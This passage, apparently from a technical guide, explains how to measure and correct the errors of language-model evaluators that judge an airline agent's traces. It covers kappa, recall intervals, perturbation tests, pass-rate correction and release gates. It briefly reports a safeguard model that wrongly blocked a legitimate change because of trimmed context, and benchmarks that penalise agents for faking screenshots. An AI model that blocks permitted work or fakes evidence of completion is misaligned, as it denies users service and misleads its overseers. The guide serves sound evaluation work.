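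Im labelled the episodes with a colleague from the same company, and the two agreed on policy compliance in only 74% of episodes, even after clarifying the criterion. All three evaluator models came from OpenAI. The exact percentages may therefore not hold in other settings, but a team can repeat the comparison on its own golden set for a few dollars.

### Other ways to cite evidence

Some evaluators need stronger evidence to give more serious verdicts. *WeaveBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on long computer tasks that combine graphical programs with code. Its evaluator splits each required output into small requirements and gives one line of evidence for each. Requirements it cannot verify earn no credit. An accusation of cheating, such as drawing a fake screenshot, sets the whole score to zero, so the evaluator may make one only if it can quote the offending passage word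 for word and its confidence is at least 0.85. The quotations stay in the output so that people can audit them. However, a stated confidence of 0.85 means little unless someone has checked how often such accusations are right.

The evaluator also opens files and screenshots itself instead of relying on a transcript. GPT-5.5's pass rate was 33.3% with this method and 53.5% when an evaluator saw only the final outputs. The gap shows how much the verdicts depend on what the evaluator can see, though the lower score is not necessarily more accurate.

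Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, ask their evaluators for the identifier of a span, which is one recorded step in a trace. Each evaluator judges a different aspect of the agent's work, such as its plan or its tool calls. On 59 test traces with 281 human-annotated errors, the evaluators together identified 95% of the errors and cited the right span for 86%. The better of two general-purpose evaluators identified 55% and cited the right span for 49%.

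The combined figures don't show how widely the specialised evaluators differ. The one for tool calls identified 97% of the errors in its area but located only 41%. Its explanations may still help a person who rereads the whole trace, but a program that used its citations to find the faulty step would usually fail. The specialised evaluators also raised apparent false alarms, some of which were real errors that the original annotators had missed.

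The UK AI Security Institute built Inspect Scout, an open-source tool for analysing transcripts, in close cooperation with Meridian Labs, according to NIST, the US standards agency. Meridian Labs' *LLM Scanner* documentation explains that the tool labels messages [M1], [M2] and so on, and that its default prompt asks the model to include these labels in its explanation. A program then links each label to the original message, so a reviewer can click through and check more quickly whether it supports the score. The airline could add the stricter checks by rejecting any answer without a valid label or a matching quotation.

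By default, Inspect Scout leaves out system messages, where many developers put an agent's policy. The airline would have to include them or supply the policy separately. Otherwise, the evaluator would judge cancellations without the rules.

### Failures with no event to cite

An agent can also fail by not taking a required action. If a customer with a business-class ticket asks to cancel and the agent wrongly refuses, the trace contains no cancellation to cite. If a program accepts a "fail" only with an event that shows the violation, the evaluator will tend to cite something irrelevant or pass the episode.

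The damage could be greater than the golden set suggests. Suppose the airline's four labelled failures from outside the flagged group are all wrongful refusals, which the evaluator misses because it cannot report omissions, and it catches the other 36 failures. It then catches 90% of the labelled failures, but the four it misses represent half of the estimated 720 failures in the month's traffic.

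When an action is missing, the evaluator should cite the event that created the duty to act and name the action that should have followed. For the wrongful refusal, it cites the customer's request and the booking record showing a business-class ticket, quotes the rule, and names the missing cancellation call. A program then searches the rest of the trace for a successful cancellation call. Code suits this search better than a language model because it can reliably check every event.

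The same method works for skipped checks. In Mohammadi's experiment, a program with eight fixed rules caught all 50 refunds that the agent issued without checking eligibility. The order of events matters too. If the airline's agent looks up the booking only after cancelling it, the record contains both events, but the check came too late.

Before measuring whether an evaluator locates errors correctly, a team must decide which step to assign an omission to. Mohammadi assigns an early stop to the last step the agent carried out, so an evaluator that names the missing next step counts as wrong about the location. Either convention is reasonable, but the evaluator must use the same one as the people who label the golden set.

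### Trimmed transcripts

An evaluator may also miss the decisive event because someone cut it from the trace. Long traces cost more to process and may not fit in the model's input, so teams often shorten them. Im's main evaluator received only the first 600 characters of each tool result, and only the beginning and end of any transcript longer than 12,000 characters. This affected 57 of the 120 labelled episodes. Restoring the full text made no significant difference in that study, so trimming doesn't explain why the evaluator passed forbidden writes.

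Trimming did cause errors elsewhere in the same study. Im also tested a safeguard in which a model checked each write before the agent made it. The model received the latest 20 messages, cut to 800 characters each, or only the latest eight if the total was too long. In one retail episode, the tool result ran to 1,304 characters and the order's status began at character 950, beyond the cut. The model rejected a legitimate change five times, more than once because it could not confirm the status, and the system ended the episode. In another, the cut removed the step in which the customer had proved her identity, and the agent gave up after three rejections. Im traced only these two cases in detail, but 59.4% of the retail tool results exceeded the 800-character limit. Im found similar cuts in the material prepared for the human labellers and repaired them before labelling began.

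Citation checks have to account for trimming. The program should compare citations with the text the evaluator received, because the evaluator cannot have read an event that was trimmed out. It should also reject any claim that something is missing if the evaluator saw only part of the relevant event. Otherwise, it could accept "the record shows no insurance" when the insurance field came after the cut.

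There are safer ways to shorten a trace than cutting off the end of each message. Jia and colleagues removed repeated copies of earlier messages, which loses much less information. Inspect Scout can split a long transcript into segments, have the model judge each one separately, and combine the answers, as Meridian Labs' *Scanner Tools* documentation describes. This works best if the evidence lies within one segment. In the airline episode, however, event 4 might fall in the first segment and event 7 in the second. The first would then show an uninsured ticket and the second a cancellation, but neither alone would show a violation, so a simple rule such as a majority vote would produce a pass. Inspect Scout can also have a model combine the answers and explanations from the segments, but that model could connect the two facts only if the explanations include them. The airline can avoid the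 problem by including every booking lookup and data change in every segment.

Sometimes even the full trace lacks the evidence an evaluator needs. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) argues that the evaluator then has to gather evidence itself, for instance by running code or consulting an outside source. The airline's evaluator could query the flight database to check whether a flight departed. The program should save the answer with the date and a unique identifier, as it does for the agent's tool results. Without that record, nobody could check the citation later, because the database may have changed.

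## Measuring the evaluator's errors and correcting for them

A verdict with valid citations can still be wrong, so the airline also has to count the evaluator's errors. It runs the evaluator on the 200 golden episodes and tallies the verdicts against the gold labels in a confusion table:

| | Evaluator: pass | Evaluator: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: pass | 152 | 8 | 160 |
| People: fail | 10 | 30 | 40 |
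| Total | 162 | 38 | 200 |

The evaluator agrees with people on 152 + 30 = 182 of the 200 episodes, or 91%. Its pass recall, the share of human-passed episodes that it passes, is 152/160, or 0.95. Its fail recall, the share of human-failed episodes that it fails, is 30/40, or 0.75. It therefore misses a quarter of the failures, which can't be inferred from the 91% agreement alone.

### Cohen's kappa

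Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement, *p*<sub>o</sub>, with the agreement expected by chance, *p*<sub>e</sub>:

κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>)

*p*<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected if people and the evaluator gave verdicts at random but kept their overall shares of passes and fails. People pass 80% of the episodes and the evaluator passes 81%, so both would pass 0.80 × 0.81 = 64.8% of them and both would fail 0.20 × 0.19 = 3.8%. That makes *p*<sub>e</sub> 0.686, and kappa is (0.91 − 0.686)/(1 − 0.686), or 0.71, which means the evaluator's agreement with people is 71% of the way from chance to perfect. A program that passes everything agrees with people on 80% of the episodes, but its chance agreement is also 0.80 × 1 + 0.20 × 0 = 0.80, so its kappa is 0.

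Kappa also depends on how common failures are. Suppose the evaluator keeps its recalls of 0.95 and 0.75 but the share of failures changes:

| Share of failures | Agreement | Kappa | "Fail" verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 85% | 0.70 | 94% |
| 20% | 91% | 0.71 | 79% |
| 7.2% | 94% | 0.59 | 54% |
| 2% | 95% | 0.34 | 23% |

As failures become rarer, agreement rises because the evaluator is better at recognising passes than failures. Chance agreement rises faster, so kappa falls even though the evaluator is equally good in every row. A team should therefore report recall on passes and recall on failures next to kappa, and should not compare kappas from golden sets with different shares of failures.

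Norman and colleagues describe the extreme case. RewardBench, a set of paired answers for testing evaluators, normally puts the better answer first in every pair. Because every gold label is then "first", the observed agreement and the chance agreement both equal the share of items on which the evaluator picks "first", so kappa is 0 for any evaluator that makes an error. After they randomised the order, kappa ranged from 0.62 to 0.90.

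### Why 40 failures are few

The fail recall of 0.75 is an estimate from 40 episodes. A simple way to get a 95% interval is to add two successes and two failures to the count, which gives 32 out of 44, and then apply the usual formula:

0.727 ± 1.96 × √(0.727 × 0.273 / 44) = 0.60 to 0.86

The evaluator may therefore miss from one failure in seven to two in five. The interval for pass recall, based on 160 episodes, is narrower, from 0.90 to 0.98. An interval's width shrinks with the square root of the count, so halving the width for fail recall takes four times as many failures, about 160, and a margin of five percentage points takes nearly 300. If the airline uses only the 20 failures in its held-out test part and the evaluator catches 15 of them, the interval for fail recall widens to 0.53 to 0.89.

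These intervals assume each episode is independent evidence. If ten of the 40 failures came from one confusing insurance clause, the evaluator would probably judge all ten the same way, so the true uncertainty would be larger.

### Raw agreement and kappa in 21 evaluators

Norman and colleagues had 21 evaluators from nine providers choose the better of two answers, then compared each evaluator's raw agreement with its kappa. On MT-Bench, where experts state which answer they prefer, raw agreement exceeded kappa by 33.8 to 41.3 percentage points. The best evaluator there, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had 85% agreement and a kappa of 0.51. The average gap was 23.7 points on JudgeBench, whose labels record which answer is objectively correct, and 10.2 points on RewardBench.

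They attribute the large gap on MT-Bench between raw agreement (85%) and kappa (0.51) to chance agreement among its three labels (first answer, second answer, tie), which they put at about a third. But with chance agreement of one third, kappa would be 0.78. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from ties, because their raw agreement leaves out the items that people called ties, while kappa appears to include them, and evaluators may handle ties badly. The gap is still a good reason to distrust an agreement percentage reported alone, and readers also need to know which items a team left out before calculating it.

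An evaluator's rank depended heavily on the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth of 21 on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, while Minimax M2.7 came seventeenth and fifth. The 21 kappas ranged from 0.38 to 0.51 on MT-Bench and from 0.27 to 0.88 on JudgeBench. Because the MT-Bench range was so narrow, small differences moved a model several places. A published ranking is therefore weak evidence about which model will judge airline cancellations best.

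Some evaluators in the same experiments were both highly repeatable and biased. Norman and colleagues presented each pair of answers in both orders, so an unbiased evaluator would choose each position half the time. Position bias is the distance from that even split. Qwen 3 8B had a repeatability of 0.992, where 1 is perfect, but a position bias of 19 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a repeatability of 0.988 and a bias of 12.5 points. Swapping the answers changed Qwen's verdict on 19% of MT-Bench pairs and 37% of JudgeBench pairs, but changed Claude Opus 4.6's on only 4% and 2%. Norman and colleagues switched off or limited the models' reasoning where they could, so evaluators that reason before judging may behave differently.

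### Perturbation tests

The airline's evaluator judges one episode at a time and has no first answer to favour. Other irrelevant features could still influence it, such as the layout of the trace or the length of the agent's messages. A perturbation test changes one such feature and checks whether the verdict changes too. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, present open-source software from RAND, an American research organisation, that generates these tests. A language model rewrites existing examples, people can accept, edit or reject each one, and the evaluator then scores the results:

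| Test | What changes | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Label flip | The response now clearly breaks the rubric | The verdict reverses |
| Format | Blank lines, extra spaces or indentation | Same score |
| Paraphrase | Wording and sentence structure | Same score |
| Length | A longer or shorter version with the same facts | Same score |
| Repeat | Nothing | Same score |
| Graded samples | New samples written for each level of a scale | The intended level |
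| Agent violation | Edits make an agent's transcript break the rubric | A violation |
| Agent correction | Edits make the transcript satisfy the rubric | No violation |

For the agent tests, one model plans the edits and another makes them message by message, taking earlier edits into account. People still had to edit 14 of the 16 transcripts with planted violations, mainly because the editing model had safety restrictions. They had to edit only two of the 16 corrected transcripts.

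Dev and colleagues tested four evaluators, all since superseded, and found none that was reliable on every benchmark. On the agent transcripts, Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11 of 16 violations and recognised 15 of 16 corrected transcripts. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 14 of 16 violations but wrongly flagged four of the corrected transcripts. The researchers had planned to use Claude Sonnet 4.5 on these transcripts, but replaced it because its written reasoning often contradicted its structured score. The samples are too small to rank the models, since the 95% interval runs from 44% to 86% for 11 out of 16 and from 64% to 97% for 14 out of 16.

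Dev and colleagues also report that formatting changes generally did more harm than wording changes. On school essays scored from 1 to 6, the evaluators gave the expected score to 60% of paraphrased essays on average, but to only 35% of those with altered blank lines. However, they gave the expected score to only 37.5% of unchanged essays, so most of the apparent effect of formatting could be ordinary disagreement about the essay's score. On FORTRESS, a benchmark about dangerous requests, the evaluators did better on reformatted responses than on paraphrased ones.

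A cleaner test compares the evaluator's verdict on an altered episode with its own verdict on the original, and uses unchanged duplicates as a baseline. Suppose the airline's evaluator changes its verdict on 12% of reformatted traces and on 5% of exact duplicates. Chance variation would account for about 5 of the 12 percentage points, and reformatting for about 7. The program making the changes must leave tool results and policy text alone, because a paraphrased booking record may no longer contain the evidence.

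### Graded scores, weighted kappa and correlation

Ordinary kappa treats every disagreement alike, which is unsuitable for a scale. The airline grades its agent's explanations on three levels, from no reason (1) to a reason with the relevant rule (3). Suppose people grade 100 explanations, and two evaluators assign these numbers to levels 1, 2 and 3:

| Human level | Evaluator A | Evaluator B |
|---|---|---|
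| 1 (30 explanations) | 20, 10, 0 | 20, 0, 10 |
| 2 (40 explanations) | 5, 30, 5 | 5, 30, 5 |
| 3 (30 explanations) | 0, 10, 20 | 10, 0, 20 |

Both match the human level on 70 explanations, and their ordinary kappas are almost equal, at 0.54 and 0.55. But A is never wrong by more than one level, while B gives the top level to ten explanations without any reason and the bottom level to ten of the best. Quadratic weighted kappa captures the difference:

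κ<sub>w</sub> = 1 − *D*<sub>o</sub> / *D*<sub>e</sub>

*D*<sub>o</sub> is the average squared gap between the human and evaluator scores for the same item. *D*<sub>e</sub> is the average squared gap when every human score is paired with every evaluator score. For A, *D*<sub>o</sub> is 0.3 and *D*<sub>e</sub> is 1.1, which gives a weighted kappa of 0.73. For B, they are 0.9 and 1.3, which gives a weighted kappa of 0.31.

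Many teams report a correlation instead, but correlation does not measure how harshly the evaluator scores. If people score four explanations 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a five-point scale and the evaluator scores them 1, 2, 3 and 4, the correlation is 1 although every evaluator score is one point too low. Correlation subtracts each rater's average from that rater's scores before comparing them, which removes any constant difference. Weighted kappa for these scores is 0.71, because the constant difference increases *D*<sub>o</sub>.

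When Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored shortened essays in the RAND tests, its scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the expected ones but were off by 1.3 points on average on a six-level scale. The concordance coefficient, which penalises differences in average and spread much as weighted kappa does, was 0.60. Reports of graded scores should therefore include the average signed difference between the evaluator's scores and people's. It shows whether the evaluator tends to score higher or lower than people do, which weighted kappa and the average absolute error don't show.

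### Whether the evaluator is as good as another person

The evaluator's kappa of 0.71 means little until the team compares it with the kappa between two human labellers. The two labellers in the earlier example, who agreed on 92% of 200 episodes and each marked 40 as failures, have a kappa of 0.75. By this measure, the evaluator does almost as well as a second labeller.

The alternative annotator test turns this comparison into a formal decision. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, recommend having at least three people label the same 50 to 100 items. The test then runs as follows:

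1. Leave out one person. For each item, measure how well that person's label matches the labels of the remaining people, and do the same for the evaluator.
2. Count the share of items on which the evaluator matches the others at least as well as the omitted person does, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the evaluator. Ties count towards both.
3. Subtract a margin, ε, from the person's share to reflect the higher cost of human labels. Calderon and colleagues use 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained labellers and 0.1 for crowd workers.
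4. Use a paired *t*-test to check whether the evaluator's share is significantly higher than the reduced human share.
5. Repeat for each person, with a correction for running several tests. The evaluator passes if it wins against at least half of them.

The choice of margin can decide whether the evaluator passes. Suppose three people label 100 airline episodes, and we compare the evaluator with one of them on how well each matches the other two. The evaluator does better on six episodes, worse on ten, and equally well on 84. It therefore does at least as well as the labeller on 90% of episodes, while the labeller does at least as well as the evaluator on 94%. The test subtracts the margin from the labeller's share, so with a margin of 0.2 the evaluator has to beat 74%. Its lead of 16 points is significant, since the standard error of the difference is four points. With a margin of 0.1 it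 has to beat 84%, and its lead of six points is not significant.

In Calderon and colleagues' experiments, for nine of ten datasets, at least one of six models passed with some form of prompt. Success also varied between criteria within a dataset. On photographs of skin lesions, every model tested passed on questions about colour, but the models struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. The airline should likewise run the test separately for each criterion.

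The test has a serious weakness when failures are rare. Suppose three people agree on all 100 randomly chosen episodes and fail seven of them. A program that marks every episode as a pass ties with each person on 93 episodes and loses on seven, so its share is 93% and each person's is 100%. With the margin for experts, the program has to beat 80%, so it passes the test against all three people without reading an episode. Calderon and colleagues propose a modified version for imbalanced labels, which the airline would need.

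*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a chance-corrected measure of agreement, Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but allows more than two raters. The test also works when different people label different items, as long as each item has at least three human labels. It repeatedly draws a random sample of items with three labels each, replaces one human label per item with the evaluator's, and recalculates alpha. The evaluator passes if the test rules out, at the 5% level, an increase in disagreement of 10% or more. In the example above, the program that passes everything would reduce alpha from 1 to 0.48, so it would fail.

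Omar and colleagues applied the test to 18 models and 20 datasets. With a standard prompt that asked for reasoning, evaluators passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. When each model used its best prompt, that rose to 95. On one dataset that also had independent correct answers, eight of the nine evaluator set-ups that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. About 100 items were often enough for the test, although yes-or-no labels need more. Omar and colleagues advise against the test when human agreement is below 0.2, because an evaluator that answers at random can then pass.

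The airline has only two labels per episode, so it would need a third person to label at least 100 episodes. A pass would justify using the evaluator in place of one more labeller, but would not show that its verdicts are right, because it may make the same mistakes as the labellers.

### Correcting the pass rate

Even a good evaluator reports a distorted pass rate, but the team can correct it if it knows both recalls. Let θ be the true pass rate, *q*<sub>1</sub> the pass recall and *q*<sub>0</sub> the fail recall. The evaluator's passes come from two groups: good episodes that it recognises, which make up θ*q*<sub>1</sub> of the total, and bad ones that it misses, which make up (1 − θ)(1 − *q*<sub>0</sub>). The observed pass rate *p* is therefore

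*p* = θ*q*<sub>1</sub> + (1 − θ)(1 − *q*<sub>0</sub>)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (*p* + *q*<sub>0</sub> − 1) / (*q*<sub>0</sub> + *q*<sub>1</sub> − 1)

With recalls of 0.95 and 0.75, this becomes θ = (*p* − 0.25)/0.70. If the evaluator passes 88% of one agent version's episodes and 67% of another's, the true pass rates are 90% and 60%. The evaluator's errors lower the better version's pass rate by 2 points and raise the worse version's by 7, which reduces the difference between them from 30 points to 21. The two kinds of error cancel only when the true pass rate is (1 − *q*<sub>0</sub>)/(2 − *q*<sub>0</sub> − *q*<sub>1</sub>), which is 83% for this evaluator.

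The formula comes from medical testing, where epidemiologists have used it since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. It requires *q*<sub>0</sub> + *q*<sub>1</sub> to be greater than 1, and works badly when the sum is only slightly greater. For example, Im's main evaluator had a pass recall of 0.985 and a fail recall of 0.077 when measured against the benchmark's own scoring, so the denominator is about 0.06. An error of one percentage point in the observed pass rate would become a 16-point error in the corrected rate.

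### Intervals that include the golden set's uncertainty

The recalls are themselves estimates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give an interval for the corrected rate that allows for this. For *n* production episodes and a golden set with *m*<sub>0</sub> failures and *m*<sub>1</sub> passes, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

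[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)²*q*<sub>0</sub>(1 − *q*<sub>0</sub>)/*m*<sub>0</sub> + θ²*q*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *q*<sub>1</sub>)/*m*<sub>1</sub>] / (*q*<sub>0</sub> + *q*<sub>1</sub> − 1)²

If the evaluator scores 10,000 episodes and passes 88%, an interval that treats its verdicts as correct runs from 87.4% to 88.6%, which excludes the corrected estimate of 90%. Lee and colleagues' interval, which includes small-sample adjustments, runs from about 85% to 96%. For the version with an observed rate of 67%, their interval runs from about 50% to 67%. Scoring more production episodes would hardly narrow either of these last two intervals, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the 200 labels.

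In simulations by Lee and colleagues, intervals that ignored the evaluator's errors almost never contained the true rate, while their method's intervals did so about 95% of the time. They also tested the method on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of chatbot answers. The correction brought the average bias close to zero for all six models tested, but the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

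The best mix of labels depends on the pass rate. At a true rate of 90%, more than four fifths of the variance comes from the uncertainty about pass recall, because wrongly failed good episodes are more numerous than missed bad ones. At 60%, more than four fifths comes from fail recall. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten episodes of each kind first, then choosing the rest so that

*m*<sub>0</sub> ≈ (1/*p* − 1) × √((1 − *q*<sub>0</sub>)/(1 − *q*<sub>1</sub>)) × *m*<sub>1</sub>

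For 200 labels, this rule gives about 47 failures at an observed rate of 88% and 105 at 67%. It assumes that both recalls are close to 1. With a fail recall of 0.75, minimising the variance directly gives 36 and 114 failures respectively. The airline's 40 failures are therefore close to ideal for estimating a pass rate near 90%, though too few to estimate fail recall precisely. A team that mainly wants to know how many bad episodes the evaluator passes should collect more failures than the rule gives.

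Labelling by hand can also give a more precise estimate than the corrected evaluator. If the true pass rate is 90% and people label 200 random episodes, the share they pass has a margin of error of 4.2 percentage points. The corrected evaluator's margin is about 5.1 points, even though it uses the same number of labels plus 10,000 evaluator verdicts. Lee and colleagues calculate that if both recalls are 0.90, the corrected evaluator is more precise only when the true pass rate is between 17% and 83%, and that if both are below about 0.85, it is never more precise.

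The golden set becomes worthwhile when the airline reuses it. Labelling by hand would take another 200 labels each month, but the recalls measured on the golden set can correct every month's rate as long as they don't change. Comparisons over time are also more precise than the intervals for single months would imply, because any error in the recalls affects both months in a similar way. If the observed rate drops from 88% to 86%, the corrected drop is 2/0.70, or 2.9 points. It would be 3.6 points if fail recall were really 0.60, and 2.5 points if it were 0.86.

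### When the golden set differs from production

The airline's golden set contains 20% failures, but its traffic contains about 7.2%. The correction formula still works because it uses the evaluator's recalls, not the share of failures in the golden set. If the true pass rate is 92.8% and the recalls are unchanged, the evaluator passes 90.0% of the traffic, and the formula recovers 92.8%. A simpler method would subtract the evaluator's average error on the golden set, where it passed 81% and people passed 80%. That would give 89.0%, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected 90.0%. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations, where only their formula, out of five methods, remained unbiased when the share of passes changed.

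But the correction works only if the recalls are the same in production as in the golden set, and the way the airline chose its episodes makes that doubtful. Suppose the evaluator caught 29 of the 36 flagged failures and one of the four unflagged ones. With the sampling weights of 10 and 90, fail recall in the traffic is (29 × 10 + 1 × 90)/720, or 53%, compared with 75% in the golden set. If pass recall stays at 0.95, the evaluator passes 91.6% of the traffic. Correcting that figure with a fail recall of 0.75 gives a pass rate of 95.1%, so the airline would report a failure rate of 4.9% when the true rate is 7.2%.

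One remedy is to use the weighted recalls in the formula. Another is to correct each group separately and then combine the results, which Lee and colleagues suggest for features such as response length. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also builds the evaluator's error rates into the estimate, and one version of its method lets those rates differ between groups. Neither remedy makes up for missing labels. With one success in four, the interval for fail recall runs from 5% to 70%, so the airline's next labels should go to failures outside the flagged group.

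### How many labels an evaluator can save

If the labelled episodes are a random sample of the traffic, subtracting the average error is a sound method. Statisticians call it prediction-powered inference. It takes the evaluator's pass rate on a large number of unlabelled episodes and adds the average difference between human and evaluator verdicts on the labelled ones:

estimate = (evaluator's pass rate on *N* unlabelled episodes) + (human pass rate − evaluator's pass rate on *n* labelled episodes)

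Suppose the 200 labelled episodes were a random sample, and the evaluator passes 82% of 10,000 others. On the labelled episodes, the human pass rate was 80% and the evaluator's was 81%, so the corrected estimate is 82% + (80% − 81%), or 81%. An improved version takes a weighted average of this estimate and the human pass rate, with less weight on the corrected estimate when the evaluator's verdicts correlate less with the human ones. Here the best weight for the corrected estimate is about 0.7, which gives 80.7%. The margin of error is 3.9 percentage points, compared with 5.5 for the 200 human labels alone. People would have to label about 400 episodes to reach 3.9 points without the evaluator.

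*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that an evaluator's pass-or-fail verdicts can multiply the effective number of human labels by at most 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between human and evaluator verdicts. This limit applies to any unbiased method that uses no further information about the individual items, however many episodes the evaluator scores. In the airline's confusion table ρ is 0.71, so the limit is 2.04. At a failure rate of 7.2%, the same recalls give a limit of only 1.57. A more accurate evaluator would raise the limit sharply, to about 9 with 20% failures and recalls of 0.99 and 0.95.

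They also show that the limit is at most 2 whenever the evaluator agrees with people no more often than the agent under test succeeds, which is usual when an older model judges a newer and better one. In their experiments on two benchmarks, the limit exceeded 2 only when leading models of the time judged a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. The result matters less where checking a task is easier than doing it. The airline's evaluator can compare a finished trace with a written policy, while the agent has to gather the same facts during a conversation, so a good evaluator might save far more than half the labels.

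High agreement doesn't guarantee that an evaluator will reduce the number of human labels needed or give an unbiased pass rate. With 91% agreement, the reported pass rate could be nine points too high or too low if all the errors went in one direction. The airline's evaluator is only one point too high on the golden set because its ten missed failures nearly cancel its eight false alarms. An evaluator that passed 80% of episodes at random would have no bias on that set and would agree with people 68% of the time, but it wouldn't reduce the number of labels needed.

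The bias can also differ between agents, and Dorner and colleagues show that this can reverse a ranking. Suppose an evaluator decides for itself whether each of 100 cancellation requests should succeed, and gets ten of them wrong. Agent X makes the same mistake on eight of those ten and no other mistakes, so its true score is 92. Agent Y makes the same mistake on four and no others, so its true score is 96. The evaluator marks an agent wrong whenever the two disagree, so it gives X 98 and Y 94. An airline that relied on these scores would pick the worse agent, and correcting both scores with the same recalls would not change the order. To rank the agents properly, the airline would have to label a random sample of each agent's episodes and correct each score separately.

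## Testing a new prompt version within a tolerance

The recalls used in these corrections apply only to the exact version of the evaluator they were measured on, and teams often rewrite prompts. With a pass recall of 0.95, the airline's evaluator wrongly fails about 460 good episodes in a month of 10,000 episodes, and the staff who review its "fail" verdicts complain. An engineer who has not seen the gold labels adds a line to the prompt telling the evaluator to ignore minor departures from procedure. The airline runs a release test before it uses the new prompt.

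### The steps of a release test

1. The team writes down what the new prompt must achieve before anyone runs it. The airline sets floors of 90% for pass recall and 70% for fail recall. It also sets tolerances: agreement may fall by at most 2 percentage points, and neither recall by more than 5.
2. It lists the critical slices, small groups of episodes where an error would do the most harm, such as wrongful refusals. Slices of four or five episodes are too small for statistics, so any new error in one needs a named person's approval.
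3. It freezes the model, settings, schema, citation checks and golden set, so that only the prompt differs.
4. It runs both prompts on the same episodes over the same days. Reusing the old prompt's stored verdicts would be cheaper, but a change at the provider in the meantime would then look like an effect of the new prompt.
5. A program compares each prompt's verdicts with the gold labels and with the other prompt's verdicts. A missing verdict counts as an error.
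6. The program checks the floors, then checks whether the data rule out a loss larger than each tolerance.
7. Someone reads every episode on which the verdict changed.
8. The team records the versions, results, reasons and decision, for rejected prompts as well.

The airline needs floors as well as tolerances because small losses add up. Five successive prompts could each lose four points of fail recall, stay within a five-point tolerance every time, and together lower recall from 75% to 55%.

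*Rethinking LLMOps for Fraud and AML* (2026) describes a similar gate for systems that help investigate fraud and money laundering. The gate lets a new evaluator replace the current one only if it is no worse on high-risk cases. Each stage logs the dataset, prompt, model, settings and policy version.

### The second prompt on the 200 episodes

The new prompt passes 159 of the 160 episodes that people passed and fails 27 of the 40 that people failed. Agreement rises from 91% to 93%, and kappa from 0.71 to 0.75, but fail recall drops from 75% to 67.5%, which is below the floor. A team that looked only at agreement and kappa would miss this drop and release the prompt.

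The loss would be even harder to see in production. If the recalls hold there and 7.2% of episodes are failures, agreement would rise from 94% to 97% even though the evaluator would miss 54 more failures a month.

Comparing the two prompts episode by episode gives more detail:

| | People: pass | People: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both prompts right | 151 | 24 | 175 |
| Only the new prompt right | 8 | 3 | 11 |
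| Only the old prompt right | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Both prompts wrong | 0 | 7 | 7 |

### McNemar's test

The 182 episodes on which both prompts were right or both were wrong don't help to decide which prompt is better. McNemar's test therefore uses only the other 18. If the prompts were equally accurate, each change would be as likely to be a correction as a new error, like the toss of a coin. With *b* corrections and *c* new errors, the test statistic is

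χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = (11 − 7)² / 18 = 0.89

which corresponds to a *p*-value of 0.35. With so few changes it is safer to work from the coin tosses directly. The exact test adds up the chances of every split at least as uneven as 11 to 7, which gives 0.48. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, consider the exact test too conservative and prefer a "mid-*p*" version, which counts only half the chance of the observed split. That gives 0.36, so there is no good evidence that either prompt is more accurate overall.

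The mid-*p* value is 0.02 for the passes, where the split is 8 to 1, and 0.34 for the failures, where it is 3 to 6. The gain on passes is therefore probably real. For the failures, nine changed episodes are too few to tell whether the new prompt catches them as well as the old one, so the 0.34 is not evidence that it does. A split of 3 to 6 would be unsurprising even if the true loss were 15 points.

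Medical researchers have often made this mistake. According to *Evaluating rural health outcomes*, a review of 88 reports on whether treatments were equivalent found that 59 claimed equivalence because a test showed no significant difference.

### Non-inferiority

A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the new version by assuming that it is worse by more than a stated margin until the data rule that out. For an evaluator, this margin is the tolerance. In medicine, it is the largest loss that doctors would accept, and *Equivalence and noninferiority trials* says that researchers must specify and justify it in advance.

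The test needs a lower bound on the change. If *n* is the number of episodes in the group, an approximate one-sided 95% bound is

(*b* − *c*)/*n* − 1.645 × √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*

The new prompt meets a tolerance if this bound is above minus the tolerance:

| Measure | Observed change | Lower bound | Tolerance | Shown to be within it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | +2.0 points | −1.5 points | 2 points | Yes |
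| Pass recall | +4.4 points | +1.3 points | 5 points | Yes |
| Fail recall | −7.5 points | −19.7 points | 5 points | No |

The last row means that the airline would take a risk of unknown size by releasing the prompt. It does not prove that the true loss exceeds five points, because the data are also compatible with a small gain.

Some gates instead allow the new version unless there is evidence that it is worse. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) describes one that an IT consulting firm uses for systems that answer questions from a client's documents. It calculates the probability that the new version's pass rate is more than three points below the old one's. By default, the statistical part of the gate blocks the release if that probability is at least 80%, sends it to a person if it is at least 50%, and otherwise allows it. In the paper's simulations of real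 regressions, the gate's stricter profile let through 22% to 35%, compared with 29% to 42% for a naive gate.

Zeloni and colleagues' method gives a probability of about 66% for the airline's fail recall, so a person would have to decide. The method treats the two runs as independent even when they share the same episodes. This makes the gate more lenient here, although Zeloni and colleagues call it conservative. Ignoring the pairing adds uncertainty, which pulls the probability towards 50%. A calculation that pairs the runs by episode gives about 73%.

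### How many failures the test needs

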